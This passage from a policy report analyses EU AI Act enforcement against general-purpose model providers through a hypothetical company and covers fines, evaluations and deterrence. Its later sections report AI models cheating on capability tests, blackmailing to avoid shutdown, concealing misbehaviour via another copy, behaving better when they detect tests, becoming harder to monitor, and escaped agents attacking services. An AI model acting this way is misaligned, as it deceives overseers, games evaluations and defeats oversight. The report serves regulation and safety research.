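| Ordered measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary | Yes |
| Interim measures | An apparent breach creates an urgent risk of serious damage | Yes |
| Preliminary findings and the company's reply | The Commission is considering a fine | Not if it wants to impose a fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Yes |
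| Judicial review | The provider goes to court | The provider decides |

### Who can prompt a case

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, but whistleblowers, downstream providers and the national authorities that supervise products can alert it to problems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, explains that a national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs help with its own work. For example, an authority investigating a medical chatbot might find that the underlying model caused a fault.

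The institute also sees a possible route to the Commission for people who have no complaint channel of their own, such as a university researcher who finds that Larkmoor's model evades its safeguards. Under Article 85, anyone may complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account and could then turn to the Commission. The institute admits that nobody has confirmed this reading. The article refers to the "relevant" authority, so it may cover only complaints about the AI systems that authority supervises.

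The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model if a simple majority of its 60 members (at least 31) agrees. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the relevant facts and reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the panel (20 members) can authorise a request for information, which the Commission may then send to the company.

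Two weeks is quick for a public body, but getting 31 experts to agree may take much longer. The panel's alert is therefore better suited to a danger that builds over months than to an escaped agent. In an emergency, the AI Office can act without an alert.

### Informal talks and formal requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these talks, officials discuss a company's methods with its staff and suggest improvements. The Office may use its formal powers if the talks aren't enough. This approach follows Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion and suits honest disagreements about method, such as how many attempts a test needs.

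Informal contact suits Larkmoor's case less well, because a friendly call about the fifty attempts would reveal to managers that somebody had talked. A formal request for the computing logs of every test in the model report would be safer, since it would cover the hacking logs without singling them out.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before making a request, but does not have to, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

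Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a process in which a company that doesn't answer a request gets a second one and can then be fined. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It doesn't require a second request first, though sending one may be sensible.

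There is some confusion about whether a company may ignore a less formal request. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision, and says outsiders didn't know which kind OpenAI and Anthropic had received. Mondaq makes the same distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and says a company needn't answer a simple request about them. It describes no such choice for a provider asked about its model under Article 91.

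Mondaq also describes powers to inspect company premises and interview staff when investigating AI systems. The AI Office apparently can't use these powers to investigate a model, so it couldn't summon the engineer's colleagues to ask how many attempts they ran. It would have to rely on documents, voluntary conversations and its own tests. The lack of interview powers matters in a case like this because a team that cut corners may also have kept poor records.

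### Testing the model on the Commission's terms

If the company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model to check compliance. The Act also lets it evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, even if it hasn't requested information first. A case about Larkmoor's broken promise might not need an evaluation, because the logs would be enough to decide it.

The European Commission must specify in a formal decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It may ask for the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for any access the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The decision can also set minimum speeds. Without one, Larkmoor could technically comply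 by providing a connection so slow that five hundred attempts would take a year.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This goes further than the promise in the Code not to store evaluators' inputs, though officials would find it just as hard to confirm compliance on the company's own computers. Running the model on publicly owned computers would solve this problem but create a worse one, because a thief could then try to steal the weights from the Commission.

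Outside experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. The Commission may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

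These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would exclude some of the people best able to do the work, since METR has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI and Apollo Research has one at OpenAI. An expert must file a declaration of interest, keep information secure and remain independent throughout the appointment. The company can object to an expert, but its objection succeeds only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't qualify. This standard is high, but a lower one would let companies use objections to delay every evaluation.

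### Binding commitments and orders

If the AI Office opens a structured dialogue, Larkmoor might offer to settle the matter by promising to repeat the tests with five hundred attempts, let an outside evaluator watch, and restrict the model's help with hacking until the results are in. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which also lets a company settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

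Commitments reduce a risk much sooner than years of litigation would. But they leave other companies unsure what the law requires, because the Commission never has to decide whether fifty attempts were enough. Publishing the commitments, with trade secrets removed, would let other developers learn something from the case.

The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are less clear. The procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if a company breaks its commitment, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring "a measure requested under Article 93". Larkmoor might argue that a promise it volunteered isn't a measure the Commission requested. EU competition law avoids this argument by expressly allowing fines for broken commitments. The Commission could still fine Larkmoor for the original breach, but it would have to prove the case it had agreed to drop.

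Article 93 also lets the Commission "request" measures without the company's agreement, though a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission may require the company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of the provision, only measures to reduce a risk require an evaluation first, and that evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.

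Strangely, the Act attaches this condition to a measure such as an extra filter but apparently not to withdrawal, which is much harsher. The Commission would still want strong evidence before ordering the withdrawal of a widely used model, because a court could annul an order that went further than necessary. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, which normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes an order.

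### Stopping a model before proceedings open

An evaluation could take months, and a dangerous model may be days from release. The procedural regulation therefore allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on an initial review of the evidence.

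If Larkmoor were about to release a model that could take over hospital networks, and the logs showed that Larkmoor had skipped most of the promised tests, both conditions might be met. A frightening model wouldn't be enough without signs of a breach. The Commission would also struggle to use this power against a model in testing, given the dispute over whether the Act covers such models.

The legal basis for interim measures looks vulnerable. The Commission adopted the regulation mainly under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A company could argue that the power to block a product launch goes well beyond procedural detail and that only the legislature could have granted it. The Commission could reply that interim measures protect the proceedings that follow, and that the Act already lets it restrict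 or withdraw models. A court would be more likely to scrutinise the first interim measure because the regulation sets no maximum duration for one.

### The company's right to reply

Before fining Larkmoor, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings, so it may already have most of its evidence when it sends those findings.

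The company gets at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission can extend the deadline for good reason. Three weeks is short for a technical dispute about hundreds of test runs, but the company will usually have known for months what the Commission was asking about. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. This limit keeps the company from overwhelming officials with argument.

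Once Larkmoor has the preliminary findings, the Commission gives it the documents cited in them, with other companies' secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not share it with Larkmoor.

This arrangement matters because the Commission may judge one company by comparing it with others. Suppose the Commission states in its findings that Larkmoor's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is far looser than its rivals'. The rivals' full safety frameworks contain secrets, so Larkmoor's outside experts could check the comparison, but its own engineers would see only an edited version. Even the outside experts generally can't see internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel. If a panel alert had started the case, Larkmoor might never learn how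 the panel's members decided to issue it.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that provider can give its views before the Commission closes it. The Commission can reopen the case if the company gave it false or incomplete information, if the measures it ordered don't work, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

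### Time limits and the court

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues or recurs, the five years start when the breach stops. An information request, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time when a court case suspends the limit.

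If Larkmoor's breach ended on 1 June 2028, the Commission would have until June 2033 to impose a fine. A request for the logs in September 2029 would move the deadline to September 2034, and further steps could extend it to June 2038 at the latest. This leaves time for evidence to emerge slowly, for instance when an employee changes jobs and feels free to speak. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and certain enforcement steps can restart that period.

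Larkmoor can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 gives the court unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The risk of an increase should discourage companies from suing only to bargain for a lower figure. Under the EU treaties, going to court doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, but the judges can suspend it if the company asks. For a company ordered to withdraw its main product, the ruling on suspension may matter more than the final judgment.

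### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is turnover in the previous financial year, the ceiling is:

max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
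|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% |

The smallest companies can face the heaviest fines relative to their size, but the Commission must keep any fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The same ceiling applies to all four grounds for a fine: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Future of Life Institute thinks the first ground probably also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model.

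Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing information or access as for other breaches, though some commentary gives a lower one. Christoph puts it at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match the ones Mondaq gives for a different offence under Article 99, when providers of AI systems mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products. The mistake matters because a lower maximum would reward obstruction. If it were 1 percent, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could hide a serious breach by refusing to hand over its logs and risk a fine of €200 million, when the logs might expose it to one of €600 million.

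Article 101 also has a gap, because it expressly grants only the power to impose fines. Its rules for setting the amount mention periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for each day that a company fails to comply. Such payments would put more pressure on a stalling company than a one-off fine, which stays the same however long the company takes to hand over its logs.

### When a fine is enough to deter

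Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover would lose €100 million by delaying a release to finish its safety tests. If it cares only about money, it will wait when the expected fine exceeds the cost of the delay. With *p* as the chance of a fine, *F* as its size and *C* as the cost of delay, that means:

*p* × *F* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *F*

If the company expected the maximum fine of €600 million, *p* would have to exceed 100 ÷ 600, or one in six, for the fine alone to deter it. If it expected a fine of €150 million, *p* would have to exceed two in three. If the delay cost €1 billion, the maximum fine wouldn't be enough even if it were certain.

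The chance of a fine is the product of the chances of success at each step. If the Commission has a 50 percent chance of discovering the breach, a 60 percent chance of then proving it, and an 80 percent chance of defending the fine in court, the overall chance is 24 percent, comfortably above the one in six needed to deter the company. But the company may not pay for years. If it can earn 10 percent a year on its money and pays after four years, a fine of €600 million costs it about €410 million in today's terms. The required chance then rises to just over 24 percent, so the fine narrowly fails to deter.

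Higher ceilings on fines would strengthen deterrence. Christoph notes that the maximum is 4 percent of turnover under EU data protection law and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. At 6 percent, expecting a one-in-twelve chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter the company in the first calculation. Finding more breaches also raises the expected fine, so spending on auditors and access to logs may deter as much as a higher ceiling.

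The calculation leaves out the Commission's power to withdraw a product from the market. If this company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it would take in about €333 million a month there. A two-month withdrawal would cost it roughly €667 million in revenue, more than the largest possible fine, though the loss in profit would be smaller. Withdrawal is therefore the nearest equivalent to losing a licence in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. If a company believes that the Commission would never withdraw a product that millions of Europeans use, the fine has to provide most of the deterrence. Bad publicity and lawsuits also deter companies, but their effects are harder to predict.

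### What promises under the Code do to the amount

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice and any that the Commission made binding under Article 93. Article 101 doesn't specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, or by how much.

A company that kept nearly all its promises and made one careless mistake has a good claim to a lower fine. Signing alone shouldn't lower the fine, though, or companies could sign the Code just to protect themselves from large fines. Larkmoor's promises might even count against it. It had written down that five hundred attempts were necessary, so it would struggle to claim that it didn't know fifty were too few. The promise is evidence of negligence at least, and perhaps of intent. A non-signatory has made no commitments to count in its favour, but it can still point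 to careful work when the Commission considers what fine is proportionate.

A discount also weakens deterrence. Suppose the Commission would normally fine a company €200 million but takes off a quarter because it signed the Code. If delaying a release would cost the company €100 million, the chance of a fine must be two in three, rather than one in two, to deter a breach. The discount can still be reasonable, because a signatory gives the AI Office detailed reports that make its breaches easier to find, but only if the better chance of detection outweighs the smaller fine. A published method for calculating fines would let companies and the public judge whether it does.

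### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office has so far kept to the milder enforcement measures. The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had its enforcement powers. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official said on 31 July 2026 that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

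Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she didn't name them. Other developers hadn't received any, because the Office had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release.

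The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. The companies had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal questions. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Euractiv reported them on 26 August.

Reports of the autumn's events are harder to reconcile. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) said that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies about the risks of their models. Constantin, relaying a Euronews report, wrote that both had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also place the questions about the incidents in October. But according to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November.

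The most likely explanation is that there were at least two rounds of requests and that the reports don't always distinguish them. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* mentions two requests to each company and says the replies arrived on 24 November. Virkkunen is the best source for the date of the later round, since her department sent it. The Commission asked about the number and location of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

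On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The two statements are compatible because the Commission could plan to open proceedings without having decided to do so. This also explains why Euronews could describe the companies as under investigation in October, when no formal proceedings existed. By early December, the Commission had not announced any infringement or fine.

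Any case about the summer incidents would face a problem with dates, in addition to the dispute over models in testing. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic break-ins took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. The companies could argue that they can't be fined for conduct before that date. The Commission could answer that the duties had applied since August 2025, but a safer case would concern failures that continued after 2 August. For example, the Commission might show that a company still hadn't properly assessed the risk that its agents would escape. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would fit that approach.

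Uuk reports that The Future Society, Pour Demain and other civil society groups have asked EU leaders to follow the requests with the full range of powers, including evaluations and fines. The Commission was reasonable to start with questions, since it needed facts and both companies were talking to it. An evaluation would now probably be more useful than a third set of questions because, according to Virkkunen, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

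### Forty people and a growing list of tasks

The AI Office can't use all these powers at once. In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph reports that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is roughly four times the size of the safety unit, though staff elsewhere in the Office also work on these models.

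Forty specialists can read the reports of a few companies, but evaluations would take more work. If each one occupied five people for three months, four at once would take half the unit. The Commission can hire outside experts to do some of this work, but its own staff would still have to choose the tests, check the results and defend them against a company with far more engineers.

Since the 2026 amendments, the Office also enforces rules on AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and on those built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its new tasks include checking that chatbots tell users they aren't human and that companies don't offer prohibited systems. There is a good case for letting one office supervise both ChatGPT and the model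 behind it, since a fault in one may come from the other. But a busy office may deal with a complaint about an unlabelled deepfake before a doubtful argument about catastrophic risk, because the complaint is easier to handle.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise without adding permanent staff. Its members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three members, according to the European Commission. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and models that are hard to monitor. National authorities can also ask it for help, under the rules published on EUR-Lex.

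The field has so few experts that some members inevitably have other roles. Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio helped write the Code's safety chapter, so they know it unusually well but may be reluctant to find fault with it. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which is working inside OpenAI. Alessandro Abate is on the panel's list and is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, so he could vote on an alert addressed to that office. None of this shows bias, and the Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest. Requiring members to step aside from cases involving their clients or their own office would deal with most of the problem.

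### Pressure on the Commission

Christoph sees an advantage in central enforcement by the AI Office, because leaving data protection to 27 countries' authorities has led to delays and inconsistent decisions. The disadvantage is that a foreign government has only one institution to pressure. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the United States over trade and security.

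The United States has reason to apply such pressure, since most of the leading developers are American. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and according to Bloomberg, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would risk further tension. The political situation may have become a little easier since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The EU now hopes for more progress on a global AI agreement, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. That hope could also tempt the Commission to be lenient with American companies while it negotiates.

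It would be difficult to prove that politics had delayed or stopped a case, because replies take time to read and weak evidence is a good reason not to proceed. Anton Leicht's view that enforcement is politically fragile therefore remains plausible but untested. But the Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining the power to do so, which is some evidence against the idea that it wouldn't dare to act.

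Pressure could do the most damage before the Commission opens proceedings. Once it has opened them, it needs a formal decision to close them, and a downstream provider whose complaint started the case has a right to be heard. Before then, it can take no action on a file, and the public may never learn that the file existed. The Commission could make this harder by publishing how many information requests it has sent and how many remain unresolved, without naming the companies. It could also publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on an alert from the Scientific Panel.

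## Which features of a model the duties depend on

The Commission can order an evaluation of Larkmoor's model, but the result is useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it will once customers have it. Many of AI companies' duties depend on similar assumptions. A risk tier works only if someone can measure the ability it describes, and an order to withdraw a model works only if the company still controls the copies. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on several of these assumptions for the most advanced models.

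### Measuring what a model can do

The Code requires measurable tiers for its four specified risks, and METR's example framework measures some of them in hours of expert work. Such a tier works only if testing gives a reasonably stable number of hours. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates.

METR measures a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and worked out the length of task that it completes half the time. In simplified form, the calculation fits this curve to the results:

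*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)*ᵇ*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours. The time horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and *b* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, but it also tried scoring them in other ways.

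| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of completing a 40-hour task, if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | At least 87% |

The last column is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the scoring rule. If a company had set a tier at 40 hours, the same test runs could put the model well below or well above it. METR (2026) considers none of the three estimates robust, but still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion may well be right, but it came from expert judgment, which is harder for a regulator to check than a score.

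Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a test of whether a model can write software within the rules, but much less sense for a hacking tier, because a model that finds and exploits a bug in its test environment has shown some hacking ability.

The AI Office could ask companies to choose a scoring rule before testing and to report the results under the other reasonable rules too. If those results fall on both sides of a limit, the Code's safety margin gives the Office good grounds to treat the model as having reached the tier. Reporting this way would not help with abilities that lack a suitable test. Prandi and colleagues, for example, found no questions about evading human oversight in the public benchmarks they studied. For such abilities, the company has to defend a judgment, and the Office should expect it to say openly that it is doing so.

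### Behaving the same way in tests and in use

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The Code therefore suggests that companies document how the test environment differs from the real world, and it counts detecting a test and deliberately underperforming as a form of deception.

Several experiments suggest that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, gave it a broad goal and let it read internal emails. The model learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. In a variation published in June 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model used blackmail in about 55 percent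 of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with about 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. These statements may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or doing badly in a test on purpose. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

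Both experiments used artificial situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so neither rate is an estimate of how often a customer would see it. They do show why a low rate in testing can be too reassuring. Suppose Larkmoor's model misbehaves in a share *q* of test runs and recognises the test in a share *r* of them. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test, its rate in those runs is:

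*q* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the model misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs, recognises 80 percent of runs as tests, and misbehaves only in the others, its misbehaviour rate in unrecognised tests is 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percent. If it treats real use like the unrecognised tests, Larkmoor would have underestimated the problem by a factor of five.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, although its evaluation focused on capabilities. OpenAI had told METR about other incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. METR found the visible faults reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. A later model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, since it could have learned to hide them. A regulator that rewarded companies simply for clean test results could therefore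 encourage training that hides faults instead of removing them.

METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't settle whether a model has improved or just become better at avoiding detection, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The AI Office could ask for records of how the model behaved during internal use and compare them with the formal test results. After release, it could compare both with monitoring data from customers' use. If the three disagree, the tests should be given less weight, and the company should add a wider safety margin or restrict what the model can do unsupervised.

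### Reasoning that people can read

Much of the evidence about test recognition comes from the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as a new opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

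Parts of the Code rely on a model's reasoning being readable. Under the Code, external evaluators should get access to this reasoning, and companies may monitor it after release for signs of risk. Model reports should also disclose changes such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

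OpenAI says, however, that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

The fall in flags is encouraging but hard to interpret, because monitorability also fell. Suppose two models each misbehave 1,000 times. If a monitor catches 80 percent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 percent of the other's, it raises 800 flags for the first and 400 for the second, even though their behaviour is equally bad. Nothing published shows that this happened with Astra, but to rule it out, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the same monitor.

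Design choices could make reasoning even harder to read. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that part of Astra uses a technique called looping. A standard reasoning model writes down each step as text and reads it back to produce the next one. A looped model can pass its intermediate results through the same group of layers several times without writing them down, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to use them.

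Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Several critics accepted that the immediate effect might be small and worried more about the precedent, since rivals could copy the technique and take it further.

Without readable reasoning, a company can still monitor actions such as the commands an agent runs and the files it opens. OpenAI says its results show the need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought. But it is harder to tell from action logs why something happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

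The Code sets no minimum level of legibility, so the AI Office probably couldn't object to a looped model just because its reasoning is hard to read. But it could object to the company's justification for releasing the model. If Larkmoor argued in its report that its model was safe because monitors would notice dangerous plans, that argument would weaken once the monitors could no longer read the plans. Larkmoor would then have to find other safeguards or show that it no longer needed the monitoring.

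### Staying the same after the assessment

Even a perfect assessment describes a model only at one time and with particular tools. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that companies can draw a clear boundary around a model or system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, because their abilities depend partly on the software, tools and permissions that other people give them.

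Suppose taking over Larkmoor's simulated hospital network requires ten independent steps, and the model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If a customer adds software that checks each step and lets the model retry once after a failure, the success rate for each step rises to 96 percent, and the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent. The software has moved the model from far below METR's 50 percent limit to well above it without changing the model itself.

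Software around a model can also improve the model's behaviour. Part of the improvement in Anthropic's second vending experiment may have come from an extra AI agent that acted as chief executive. But Anthropic also switched to newer models, so the experiment can't show how much the agent helped.

The Code asks companies to consider the software, system design and computing power that they can reasonably foresee. It also requires them to update the model report when further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially change a model's abilities. Larkmoor should therefore have tested its model with software that retries failed steps, because any competent attacker would use it. It couldn't have tested every combination its customers might invent. Gardhouse and colleagues write that some risks arise only after a model becomes part of a particular agent in a particular environment.

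The duty to update also depends on the company learning about the change. Larkmoor can see when a customer retrains a model through Larkmoor's service, but it may know little about the agent software running on the customer's computers. With an open-weight model, it may see neither the retraining nor the agent software.

One remedy would be to treat an assessment as valid only for stated conditions. Larkmoor could specify in its report which tools it had tested, how long the agent could work without human approval and how many copies could run together. Customers who wanted to go beyond those limits would need Larkmoor's permission, and Larkmoor would have to test the new arrangement first. For an open-weight model, the company could publish the tested limits but couldn't enforce them technically.

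The AI Office could also ask companies to repeat a fixed set of tests every six months with the best agent software then available. This would catch improvements that no single customer had reported. The Code already provides for six-monthly updates of reports on the most capable models. Repeating the tests would be more expensive than updating the paperwork, so the Office might limit them to models close to a tier.

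### Tracing an action to someone responsible

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order supplies. A start-up built the agent on Larkmoor's model, and the agent hires another company's agent to compare prices. One of the two agents logs into a flour mill's computer system with a password it had no right to use. The mill can see that the login came from a cloud server, but it can't tell which agent was responsible or whom to call.

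Under the AI Act, Larkmoor provides the model, the start-up provides the AI system, and the bakery is a "deployer", meaning that it uses the system under its own authority. This division of roles works when each participant knows what the others have done. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the opposite situation as a "many hands" problem, in which so many organisations contribute to an outcome that responsibility becomes fragmented.

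A victim or an official may know what an AI agent did long before finding out even which company developed it. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered the connection only much later. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. The Code's reporting deadlines don't help until the developer is identified, because they start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

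The Code mentions model identification and special communication protocols as possible safeguards for agents, but doesn't require them. An identifier could work somewhat like a number plate. Each agent would attach one to its requests, and the start-up would keep a private record linking it to the customer. The mill could report the identifier without learning that the customer was a bakery, and a regulator with legal authority could ask the start-up for the customer's name.

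An identifier would be most useful for accidents involving honest companies. A criminal could remove it from an open-weight agent, and an agent that had escaped a test might never have had one. Banks and other sensitive services could refuse requests from unidentified agents, but they would have trouble telling some of those agents from people. Identifiers would still leave fewer cases in which nobody knows where to start investigating.

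The EU has clarified some of the legal roles. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system with many purposes counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses. Under an amended Article 25, a company that adapts a system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing.

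The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. This is fair to a provider whose customer ignored the warning. It could also leave that customer, as the new provider, responsible for a system it can't properly examine, which gives customers a good reason to heed the warning.

These rules determine who owes which duty, but they can't establish what happened if nobody logged the action. When the evidence is missing, a legislature could make one participant responsible by default. The agent's provider seems the best choice in most cases, because it selects the tools and permissions and can keep the logs. In the bakery's case, the start-up could avoid responsibility by showing that the fault lay in Larkmoor's model or in the other company's agent. This would give the start-up a strong reason to keep records that identify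 the cause.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

If Larkmoor runs its model on its own computers, it can add a filter, block a customer or withdraw the model within hours. Nobody can recall published weights, so a promise under the Code or an order from the Commission to withdraw a model achieves much less when the model is open-weight.

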